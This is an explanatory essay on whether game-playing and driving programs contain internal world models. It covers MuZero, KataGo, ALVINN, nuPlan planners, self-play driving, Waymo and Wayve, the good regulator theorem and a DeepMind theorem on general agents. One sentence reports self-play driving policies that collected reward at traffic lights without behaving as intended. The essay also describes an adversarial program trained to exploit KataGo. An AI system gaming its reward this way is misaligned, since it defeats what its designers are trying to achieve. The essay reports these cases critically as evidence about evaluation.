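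A model trained this way may be accurate only for the kind of play that produced it. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (Jinke He and colleagues, 2023) compares the values MuZero's model predicts for various policies with the values those policies actually achieve. The predictions became less accurate as the policies differed more from the ones MuZero had followed in training. The paper concludes that the model cannot reliably evaluate unfamiliar policies, which limits how far planning with it can improve on the moves MuZero already rates highly. Training corrects the model's predictions for actions MuZero has tried, and MuZero seldom tries actions it rates poorly. Its search also concentrates on the moves it rates highly, so in ordinary play it may rarely depend on the parts of the model that are wrong.

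### Which situations a good record covers

A perfect record over a finite number of games cannot show that a program never fails. If a program fails in a share p of some population of games, the chance that it gets through n independent games without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once p is greater than about 3/n. A thousand games without a failure are therefore good evidence that the program fails in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of games, as long as future games come from the same population.

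Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and to the knowledge of Wang and colleagues, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings of stones. It very rarely failed this way in ordinary games. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can trigger the failure in nearly every game, so KataGo's record in ordinary games no longer predicts how often it will lose.

The same limit applies to conclusions about internal models. Good results support the conclusion that a program distinguishes the states it needs to tell apart for its task, in the situations where it got those results. The taxi networks had to identify legal turns along a short route, which doesn't require a map that still works after a detour. The orbit networks had to predict the path of an undisturbed planet, which doesn't require a law that gives the force.

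A tester can put a program in a wider range of situations by forcing unusual moves, setting a related task or training an opponent to look for mistakes. A program that passes these tests can handle those changes, but not necessarily others. The May 2023 version of the Go program KataGo won all 50 test games against the original ring attacker while searching only 32 positions per move, but lost nearly half its games against a retrained version of the attacker, even when searching 4,096.

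## Driving by reaction, by rule and with a model of hidden things

KataGo misjudged rings of stones even though it received the exact position of every stone. Drivers have the added problem that they can't see everything that matters. People walk behind vehicles, lorries block the view of junctions, and no sensor can detect where another driver intends to go. This partial observability gives the argument for internal models additional support in driving that it lacks in chess.

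### The parked van

Suppose a car is travelling down a residential street at 50 km/h. Two seconds ago, its camera showed a child walking behind a parked van, which now completely hides the child. On another day, the car reaches the same spot and its camera produces exactly the same image, but there is no child behind the van.

A deterministic policy that uses only the present image does the same thing on both days because the image is the same, so the car slows down on both days or on neither. If the policy chooses at random, the chance of slowing down is still the same on both days. If a program slows down only on the day with the child, something must have carried information forward from the earlier images.

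In chess, a table of positions can copy the moves of almost any program, so moves alone rarely reveal how a program chose them. But no table of present images can copy a car that behaves differently on these two days. (A table of complete histories could, but it would be far larger.)

A car that starts braking only when the child reappears may be too late. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 9 metres from 30 km/h. If the child steps out 12 metres ahead, the car can stop in time from 30 km/h, but from 50 km/h it hits the child at about 40 km/h.

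Someone who doubts that driving requires a model can reply that it is enough to follow a rule of thumb and slow down beside parked vans. This rule uses only the present image, and it even protects a child who was behind the van before the car turned into the street, which no memory of earlier images could do. But driving 40 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes about two seconds longer, so 20 parked vans would add about 40 seconds, nearly always for nothing. The rule also gives no reason to slow down more for the one van with a child behind it, whereas a driver who remembers seeing the child go there can almost stop at that van and pass most others at a moderate speed. The rule therefore provides part of the benefit of a memory, and how much depends on how the tester weighs delays against small risks.

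The program may not need to remember much. One stored bit, meaning "a child went behind this van", and a timer that clears it after ten seconds would distinguish the two days. The bit is a state representation of a single fact. The timer is a crude substitute for a transition model, since it reflects how long children usually stay behind vans but does not predict where this child will come out. The program could instead store the last few seconds of images and give them all to the policy, which could learn a rule of thumb such as braking if a child was near a van two seconds ago.

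The information could even be stored outside the program, in the car's speed. Suppose the car brakes when it detects the child, and the policy receives the car's speed along with the image. When the child disappears from view, the car is moving more slowly than it would be if no child had appeared. A policy with no memory could treat a low speed beside a van as a reason to stay slow.

### Control without a central model

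In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks made a general case for relying on the world in this way. In the standard robot design of the time, one part built a model of the surroundings, another used it to plan, and a third carried out the plan. Brooks objected that researchers had assumed the senses could deliver the tidy descriptions their planners needed, and he thought most behaviour needs no such description.

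Brooks built his robots in layers that each connected sensors to motors. In one robot, the bottom layer kept it away from nearby objects, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No layer maintained a map for the others to consult. A robot can sense its surroundings again at any moment, so he saw little point in keeping a record of them that might be out of date.

Brooks's argument works well for staying in a lane, because the edges of the road are nearly always in view, but less well for the child behind the van, whom the sensors can't detect. He could reply that a robot can move to get a better view, and a car that keeps further away from parked vehicles does see more of what is behind them. But without some trace of the child, the car would take this precaution equally on both days.

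An early neural network for driving came close to what Brooks recommended. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. It received 960 numbers from a camera, 256 from a laser range finder and one that it had produced from the previous image. These inputs fed a middle layer of 29 units, which fed 45 outputs representing directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van took the direction with the highest output.

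Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. For each picture, the correct answer was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. On new artificial pictures, the network came within two steps of the correct direction about 90 per cent of the time. It also drove the van along a real 400-metre path through woods at half a metre a second. Training took half an hour, while other groups at the university had spent many months writing programs that performed about as well.

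The middle layer represented the position of the road. When all the training roads had the same width, a typical unit responded to roads in one to three particular positions. When the widths varied, a typical unit responded to one edge of the road. The steering depended on this state representation, but it is a modest achievement by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because the position of the road is nearly the same as the requested output.

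ALVINN represented little else. When Pomerleau replaced the laser readings with those of an empty road, the van drove just as well, so obstacles hardly affected its steering. At a fork, the network could favour both branches and alternate between them, and it kept no record of which one the van had started to take.

The network carried forward one number, which showed whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. This rarely changes from one image to the next, so the network could have learned to copy the old value without using the new image. To prevent that, Pomerleau gave the number random values early in training.

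In 2016, engineers at NVIDIA trained a much larger network to steer from camera images by imitating human drivers. Like ALVINN, it was a demonstration of steering and did not make most of a driver's other decisions.

### A formula that beat learned planners

Premise 2 of the argument is that no manageable set of rules of thumb does well across the domain. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tests rule-based and learned planners on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. Each planner receives a detailed map and the exact positions of the other road users, so it has to decide how to drive but does not have to interpret images.

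One of the planners used the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula published in 2000 for following another vehicle:

dv/dt = a (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it aims for, s the distance to the vehicle ahead, s* a safety margin, a the acceleration limit and δ an exponent that the programmer chooses. If a = 1 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, δ = 4 and s* = 10 metres, a car travelling at 12 m/s accelerates at 0.53 m/s² when the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away. At 10 metres, it slows down at 0.41 m/s². A separate procedure picks the lanes to follow. The formula is a rule of thumb in the strict sense, because it sets the acceleration from the present speed and distance.

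Dauner and colleagues scored the planners from 0 to 100 in 1,118 situations. In closed-loop tests, the planner controls the car, and the score depends on measures such as collisions, progress and comfort. The other cars either react to it or repeat their recorded movements. In open-loop tests, the simulator replays the whole recording and compares the planner's proposed path with the path the human driver took.

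| Planner | Closed loop, traffic reacts | Closed loop, traffic replayed | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open (learned, ignores other road users) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed (rules and simulation) | 92 | 93 | 42 |

The old formula drove better than every learned planner in the comparison. This looks like a serious problem for premise 2, but the much better PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues built by extending the formula, does more than apply rules to the present situation. It repeats the following steps as it drives:

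1. Predict that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction.
2. Generate 15 possible paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane.
3. Simulate how the car would move along each path for four seconds.
4. Score each path for safety, progress and comfort.
5. Choose the path with the highest score, but brake hard if even that path leads to a collision within two seconds.

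PDM-Closed therefore has a transition model and uses it to look ahead. It is "rule-based" because people wrote it by hand, but that doesn't affect whether it has a model. Without the predictions about other road users, its score in traffic that reacts fell from 92 to 86. The predictions help even though they assume that nobody will brake or turn, perhaps because this is often nearly true for a few seconds.

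A hybrid of PDM-Closed and a learned planner won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The learned part changed only the later portion of the proposed path, which improved the open-loop score but left the driving the same.

Dauner and colleagues list several reasons not to generalise too far. Their planner never changes lanes, needs accurate maps and perception, and was tested in only one simulator. Reactive simulated drivers also tend to be unrealistically passive. Because the planners receive exact positions, the test provides little evidence of how they would handle a child whom no sensor can detect.

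### High scores for carrying on as before

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score although it received only the middle line of its lane and the car's recent motion. When it controlled the car, small errors accumulated, and in one example the car left the road. The taxi-route network similarly gave valid directions until a detour took it off its usual routes.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network on another widely used set of recordings. The network received information such as the car's past path and speed, but nothing from a camera or laser scanner. It planned about as well as systems that used those sensors, and the average distance between its planned positions and the actual ones was about 20 per cent smaller.

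Suppose that in 99 of 100 recordings a car keeps going at 10 m/s, and in the other the driver brakes at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian. A program that always predicts constant speed is right 99 times. In the remaining case, its predicted position after three seconds is off by ½ × 3 × 3² = 13.5 metres. Its average error across the 100 recordings is only 13.5 centimetres, although it would have run over the pedestrian.

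A network that has cameras can still come to rely on the car's speed, acceleration and heading if it is given them. According to *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), this information dominated the planned paths, and the networks made less use of their sensors. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests as quick and useful, and blames their weaknesses on the choice of recordings and measures. This defence is reasonable, because a test made up of moments when drivers had to change what they were doing would expose a program that always carries on as before. But it would not show how the program recovers from its own mistakes, because in an open-loop test the program never has to deal with their consequences.

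A program can also learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies networks that learn by imitating an expert. In the standard example, explained in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the images recorded from a human's driving include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these recordings learns to brake when the light is on. It makes few errors on the recordings, but it treats an effect of braking as its cause.

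Suppose the recording has ten images a second and the driver brakes once in a minute, for three seconds. A program that copies the state of the light is wrong on two of the 600 images, one when braking starts and one when it ends, so it is right 99.7 per cent of the time. But when this program controls a car, the light is off at the start, so it never brakes.

Removing the light from the images would remove the shortcut, so a network with less information could drive better. De Haan and colleagues found this kind of confusion in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings. Their remedy is to find out which inputs matter, either by letting the learner act and observe the results or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations.

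In the example of the parked van, however, the light would still be on after the child disappeared, so a program with no other memory could use it to keep braking. This helps only if something else makes the program start braking. High accuracy on recordings does not show whether a network has learned to respond to the child or only to the light.

### Driving learned through self-play

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger case against the need for explicit look-ahead. The team, at Apple, built GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, all controlled by copies of one network. The network learned by trial and error, without any recordings of human drivers. It received rewards for reaching its goals and staying in lane, and penalties for things like collisions, running red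 lights and sudden movements.

The network has six million parameters. It receives points along the lanes and road edges, nearby stop lines and traffic lights, the positions and speeds of nearby road users, its own state and its goal. It produces an action in a single pass through its layers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the policy "reactive", and it has no separate module for planning or search.

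A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The resulting policy beat the previous best results on the benchmarks nuPlan, CARLA and Waymax, the last of which uses recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. The comparison included hand-designed planners such as the one by Dauner and colleagues. On these tests, a program that reacts in a single pass did better than one that explicitly simulates its candidate paths.

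The researchers examined each of the program's failures. It had 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 situations, and they judged none of them to be its fault. In four, simulated pedestrians walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving to avoid them. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 situations, and they judged five to be avoidable and its fault. The researchers were judging a program they had developed themselves, but they published videos of the failures.

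In GIGAFLOW itself, with all the drivers set to prioritise safety, the policy averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents. People in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, but the two figures are not comparable because the simulated drivers were all copies of the same network and did not have to interpret camera images.

Some of the policy's behaviour looks like planning. When the researchers placed an obstruction 156 metres ahead, it took a different route. It turned left in front of oncoming traffic only if the oncoming car gave way, and it drove around the block when traffic made a three-point turn difficult. The network could be looking ahead internally, as Leela's does. It could also have learned to take detours around certain arrangements of lanes and obstacles because doing so had led to higher rewards. In that case it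 would resemble MENACE, whose beads reflected the consequences of moves without predicting them. The policy had ample opportunity to learn this way, since a full training run simulates over a trillion steps.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed road users one at a time to test which ones affect the network's choices. They also studied a second network, used in training, that estimates how well things will go from a given state. It gave low values to dangerous situations, such as taking a corner too fast. Such an estimate combines many possible futures into one number and does not show what the next state will be. To find look-ahead in the driving policy, researchers would have to examine its activations, as they did with Leela's.

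The simulator is partially observable. The policy does not receive other drivers' goals or temperaments, and it may not receive every nearby vehicle. Its success shows that a policy can do well without remembering the past even when some of the state is hidden, probably because most hidden facts soon affect something it can observe. A driver who is about to cut in, for example, starts to move sideways. The child behind the van is different because nothing observable changes until it may be too late. If the policy received the same inputs on both days, it would have to act the same way, however long it had trained. (Theorists have tried to prove what capable agents must remember in partially observed settings, but this conclusion follows from the definition of a function.)

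Other groups have had more mixed results. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a similar way on a detailed map of a real city, but the policies did worse than GIGAFLOW on CARLA and Waymax. The researchers attribute the gap partly to traffic lights, where the policies found ways to collect reward without behaving as intended, and to stop signs, where the policies had no incentive to stop. Copies of one network can also develop habits that people do not share. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this difference from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads, since they may act unpredictably around people.

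GIGAFLOW's policy also never had to work out from images where anything was. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a student network to drive from camera images in a simulator. Its teacher is a policy trained in GIGAFLOW's style, which receives exact positions and supplies the correct action in each situation the student gets into. This method reached a good driving score in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than trial and error from images alone.

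The method is limited by the information the student receives. If a teacher braked because it knew a child was behind the van, a student that received only the present image could not learn when to do the same. The same image would sometimes be paired with braking and sometimes not, so the student could at best learn how often to brake beside vans. A student with a memory could learn to brake when a child had just walked out of view.

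### What Waymo and Wayve put in the car

Companies with cars on real roads describe designs that include more explicit representations. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) outlines the system behind its driverless taxis. One part combines data over time from cameras, radar and lidar (laser scanners that measure distance). It produces a list of objects with their properties, along with activations that other parts of the system use. A vision-language model, which handles images and text, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, the model can signal that the car should turn around even though the lane is clear. A third part predicts what other road users will do, produces a map, and proposes paths for the car.

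This system is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller networks with a similar structure to imitate it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate program in the car checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject one that risks a collision. Waymo considers this check essential because it is hard to understand how a single network that turns images directly into steering commands reaches its decisions.

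If this description is accurate, Waymo's cars have a state representation that people can read, and at least part of a transition model, since they predict the behaviour of others. Combining sensor data over time also lets them carry information forward. Waymo does not explain how long an object stays in the representation after it disappears from view, and the case of the child depends on this. It is also unclear how much the predictions influence the choice of path, because the third part produces predictions and paths together, and a network can do that without using the predictions to choose the path. The checking program probably looks ahead, because it cannot detect a risk of collision along a future path without some estimate of where others will be.

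Waymo also gives its cars detailed maps, which it compares to a memory. A map can show a junction that a lorry is blocking from view. It represents the permanent part of the state, which the car would otherwise have to infer, so the computer can use more of its processing power for what is moving or new. A map made in advance can't show the child, however, because it covers only what is permanent.

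The British company Wayve relies more on learning. Kembhavi (2025), in *Building Worlds to Evaluate Wheels*, describes its systems as learning to perceive, plan and control directly from driving data, which leaves open what the network represents. *GAIA-2* (2025) gives a hint. It presents a Wayve program that generates driving videos and can use activations from a driving model as one of its inputs to guide the scene. If the activations help it produce the right scene, they must contain information about that scene, as a successful probe would also show. But the driving model might not use this information to drive, and a powerful video generator can fill in much of a scene by itself.

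An outside tester could learn more by staging the two days with the van. The car's speed and current sensor data would have to be the same on both days, so that neither could indicate whether there had been a child. If the car still slowed down more on the day with the child, something inside the system would have to carry that information. The result would not show whether that was a representation of the child, a few stored images or a single bit. Varying the details could help distinguish these, because a car that tracks the child's likely position should react differently if the child was running or has had time to come out on the other side of the van.

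### Simulators outside the car

Companies also use the term "world model" for programs that never drive. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial camera and lidar data for simulated drives. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind program that creates interactive scenes. It can produce situations that Waymo's cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers can also change the car's actions and see how the scene would have developed. The program therefore provides a transition model, but Waymo uses it to train and test its driving software.

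Other companies make the same division. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve uses GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2, to test its driving system in dangerous situations without risk. NVIDIA describes a driving policy called Alpamayo 1 that drives inside a generated world called OmniDreams. The policy's actions change the simulated world, which determines the images the policy receives next.

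| Developer | Program that drives | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | A policy with six million parameters | GIGAFLOW |
| Waymo | Waymo Driver | Waymo World Model |
| Wayve | A driving network | GAIA-3 |
| NVIDIA | Alpamayo 1 | OmniDreams |

A car trained in a simulator would drive exactly as before if someone deleted the simulator after training. The simulator is therefore no more evidence that the car contains a model than the program that calculates a chess tablebase is evidence that the finished table contains one. Training in a simulator could lead a network to form its own transition model, or it could only teach the network which actions tend to go well.

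The distinction is less clear at Waymo than elsewhere, because the company adapts one large system, which it also calls a world model, into both its driver and its simulator. The driver and simulator may therefore have learned some of the same things. But the car's choices depend on a transition model only if the smaller networks in the car retain predictions and use them while driving.

A network trained in a simulator can also learn from the simulator's errors. If simulated drivers always give way, for example, it can learn to exploit that and then misjudge real drivers. Waymo argues that replaying recordings is not enough because the other traffic ignores what the car does, so it uses simulations in which the other traffic reacts. Waabi, another developer, claims a 99.7 per cent "realism score" for its simulator, based on how closely a vehicle's driving there matches its driving on real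 roads. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, 2026) that companies should have to prove their simulators realistic before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. A simulator with a high average score could still be wrong about rare situations, which are the ones developers most need it for.

### Crash rates and unusual events

The best evidence that driverless cars perform well comes from real roads. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Compared with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities, they had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes in three categories: those that set off an airbag, those that caused any injury, and those that caused a serious injury or death. By August 2026, the total had passed 200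 million miles.

These are the company's own figures, and they apply to the cities and conditions in which it operates. They are far more relevant to safety than a score on recorded driving, because the cars' actions affected what happened next. They are less direct evidence about internal models. A car can crash less often because it has sensors facing in every direction, never gets tired or drunk, or keeps to the speed limit. Some of these advantages reduce the need for a model. Radar, for example, can detect vehicles through fog that blocks a camera, so the car does not have to infer that they are there.

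Even a very long record leaves room for rare failures. If a type of failure had never occurred in 170 million miles, it could still happen as often as about once every 57 million miles, by the 3/n rule. At that rate, a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, as Waymo's does, could encounter it within months. Kembhavi similarly notes that as a driving system improves and its visible errors become rarer, measuring them takes more and more miles.

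Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that Waymo published the description of its system after several incidents in which its cars killed pets. An animal that crawls under a stationary car can disappear from the sensors just as the child disappears behind the van. If the car then drives off and hits the animal, the sensors may never have detected it, the system may have detected it and then dropped it from its representation, or the system may have wrongly predicted that it would move away. An investigator could use the car's records to tell which happened, by checking whether the animal was ever on the list of objects and, if so, when it was removed.

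## What the theorems about necessary models prove

Probes and staged tests can show what one network or car contains, but a theorem could prove that every program that performs well enough must contain a model. The best-known attempt comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, argued that controlling a complex system requires making a model of it, which engineers had treated as optional. They added that the brain must also work by forming models of its environment.

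### The good regulator theorem

A regulator tries to keep some outcome steady while its surroundings change. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome, which S and R together determine. Conant and Ashby measure how much the outcome varies by its entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves a lower entropy.

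Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a greenhouse controller can heat, cool or do nothing. If the controller always does nothing, the greenhouse's temperature matches the weather and has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the controller heats in cold weather, cools in hot weather and does nothing in mild weather, the greenhouse is always mild and the entropy is zero.

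The proof starts with an optimal regulator that, in some state, chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, which is impossible if the regulator is already optimal. All the actions it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so using only one of them works equally well. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed action for each state, R = h(S) for some function h, and "model" in the theorem means only this function.

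By that definition, the 627-entry table for tic-tac-toe is a model of the game. The function h can even be constant. Suppose a deep cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as its hatch is shut. The best regulator always keeps the hatch shut, so a brick lying on the hatch counts as a model of the weather under the definition. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection about constant policies in *General agents contain world models*.

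Conant and Ashby remarked that "model" has so many possible definitions that one could make almost any claim about models true by picking the right one. They also accepted that a regulator could be just as successful without being a model, although it would be unnecessarily complex. According to the forum post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, their paper has more than 1,700 citations, but people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

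### A repair that depends on limited memory

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) points out another gap in the proof. It gives the regulator direct access to S, but a real regulator receives only some input X, such as a camera image. A modified version of the result still holds. If X determines S, the simplest optimal regulator behaves exactly as if it first worked out S and then chose an action from S alone. If X leaves S uncertain, the regulator behaves as if it first worked out P(S | X), the probability of each state given the input. But a table that maps X directly to actions can behave the same way without computing S or P(S | X).

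To show that the model must be inside the regulator, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M, and later receives further information Y. It then chooses an action using only M and Y. He proves that M must be equivalent to P(S | X) under four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. Information arrives in at least two parts, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
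3. Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as possible.
4. Y can set many different tasks. Whenever two inputs give different probabilities for S, at least one of the tasks has a different best action for each.

For example, suppose a courier hears a long traffic report in the morning, writes the shortest note that will let her choose the best road later, and learns in the afternoon where to deliver a parcel. If there is only one possible address, the note only has to name the best road. If the parcel could go anywhere, any difference in her beliefs about which roads are blocked might affect her choice, so the note has to record those beliefs and should leave out the rest of the report.

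This is a much better result, since M really is a state representation inside the regulator. But M is not a transition model, and the theorem's conditions are demanding. Neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks do not make optimal decisions, and ordinary training does not force them to store as little as possible. The theorem therefore does not show that such networks will build, remember and use models of their environments, as one reader of the post concluded. Othello-GPT can draw on every earlier move when it predicts the next one, so it does not have to compress the game into a board, but it represents the board anyway. Wentworth's conditions guarantee a state representation, but networks can evidently form one without meeting them.

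### The governor of a steam engine

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the example of an 18th-century steam-engine regulator to argue that control may not need representations. The engine's flywheel speeds up when the steam pressure rises or the workload falls. A computer could keep the speed steady by repeatedly measuring it, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and adjusting the steam valve.

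James Watt's governor controls the engine's speed without any of these calculations. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. According to the psychologist François Tonneau, van Gelder suggested that cognition is more like this kind of system than like a digital computer.

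Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the systems van Gelder and his allies described do contain stand-ins for things outside them. In the governor, the obvious candidate is the angle of the arms. When the speed is steady,

cos θ = g / (l ω²),

where θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, l is the length of the arm, ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second and g is 9.81 m/s². If the arms are half a metre long, the angle is about 38 degrees at 5 radians per second and 57 degrees at 6, so an observer can read the speed from the angle. The valve also depends on the angle. If someone held the arms up by hand, the valve would close however slowly the engine was turning.

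By the standard applied to neural networks, the governor represents one part of the engine's state, its speed, and uses it. The arms take time to move, so their angle is slightly wrong while the speed is changing, but the representations that probes and interventions reveal in neural networks are also only approximate. Representing the speed is not difficult, because the angle follows directly from the governor's only input.

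Van Gelder's example is stronger evidence against the need for a transition model. No part of the governor indicates how fast the engine would run if the valve were opened further, yet the governor controls the engine well because it has a single goal and can correct errors as they appear. A simple cruise control can hold a car's speed in much the same way.

Conant and Ashby had largely set such cases aside. They distinguished regulators that respond to an error from regulators that respond to its cause, and used a cow as an example of both. If the cow's blood cools, its body produces more heat, but if an icy wind strikes its skin, its body starts producing heat before the blood has cooled. They considered responding to errors inferior because it can never keep the outcome perfectly steady. A car that brakes only when a child steps out from behind a parked van has the same problem, and the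 delay could injure the child.

Some researchers treat the model as part of an observer's description of the regulator. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, 2020) describes Watt's governor in terms of active inference, a theory that explains behaviour by predictions and attempts to make them come true. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. Such descriptions may be useful, but if every successful regulator can be described this way, the description doesn't distinguish a program that looks ahead from a lookup table that makes the same moves.

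### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove a stronger result. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities, where P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and observes the complete state.

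The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, immediately, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal puts several of these in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of simple goals it contains. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

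The agent can be imperfect, but if the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability q, this one must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q, where δ is the failure rate. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best agent achieves a goal 60 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time. It must meet this standard for all goals up to depth n, though the proof uses only a few of them.

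In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. For example, a robot pushes a sticking door that opens with probability 0.3, and it can close the door and try again any number of times. A tester who wants to find this probability from the robot's choices alone gives it the goal of either pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in 10 attempts, or pressing a blue button and then having it open more than k times. The button the robot presses shows which bet it has taken.

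| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The best robot switches from blue to red at k = 3, so the tester can infer that the door opens about 3 times in 10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may take the worse bet only if that bet's chance of winning is at least 90 per cent of the better one's. No row of the table meets this condition, so this robot would switch at the same point. The tester can recover the whole transition model without looking inside the robot by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

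### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit at depth 5 is √(0.5 / (4 × 0.9)), or about 0.37. The estimate could then be anywhere between 0.13 and 0.87, which makes the limit almost useless. At depth 51 the limit is √(0.5 / (50 × 0.9)), or about 0.11. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the button adds one, so depth 51 corresponds to 25 attempts. Reducing the limit to 0.01 would take a depth of more than 5,500.

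A tester can recover an accurate model even from an agent that usually fails, if the agent's goals are long enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the limit on the error falls to 0.11 at depth 451. When a transition's probability P is 0 or 1, the limit is zero at any depth above 1, so the tester can recover deterministic transitions exactly.

The limit on error is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.001, with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51, it is about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents need not learn some unlikely transitions. In driving, these may include the most dangerous transitions.

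At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent does not need a transition model if all its goals must come true immediately after its first action. It only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. If one lever opens a door 90 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, the agent should pull the first, just as it should if the figures were 30 and 10 per cent. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects. All policies are then equally good, so nobody can infer the probabilities from the agent's choices.

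The researchers also tried a simplified version of their procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 for goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, with no improvement at greater depths. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error stayed above 0.15 at every depth, presumably because these agents had poor models to recover.

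Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about the failure rate, but the procedure still worked as long as the agents did well on average. It may therefore be useful for imperfect systems. However, the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit transition model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but doesn't test whether agents built in other ways have one.

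### What it means for a policy to contain a model

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model. They add that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

A program using a small lookup table could make all the choices that the main proof requires, which shows how much this limit matters. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has about 2,000 combinations of state, action and result. For bets on 25 attempts, the program could store the correct first action for each combination and each k in about 50,000 entries. Another 400 entries could store how to get from any state to any other. The tester could recover the transition probabilities from this program's choices.

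The point at which the table's entries switch from one action to the other gives the probability, so one could call the table an implicit transition model. But the program could not use the probability for anything else. Like Block's conversation machine, it would only retrieve stored responses, so changing its entries for one bet would not affect its choices about other goals.

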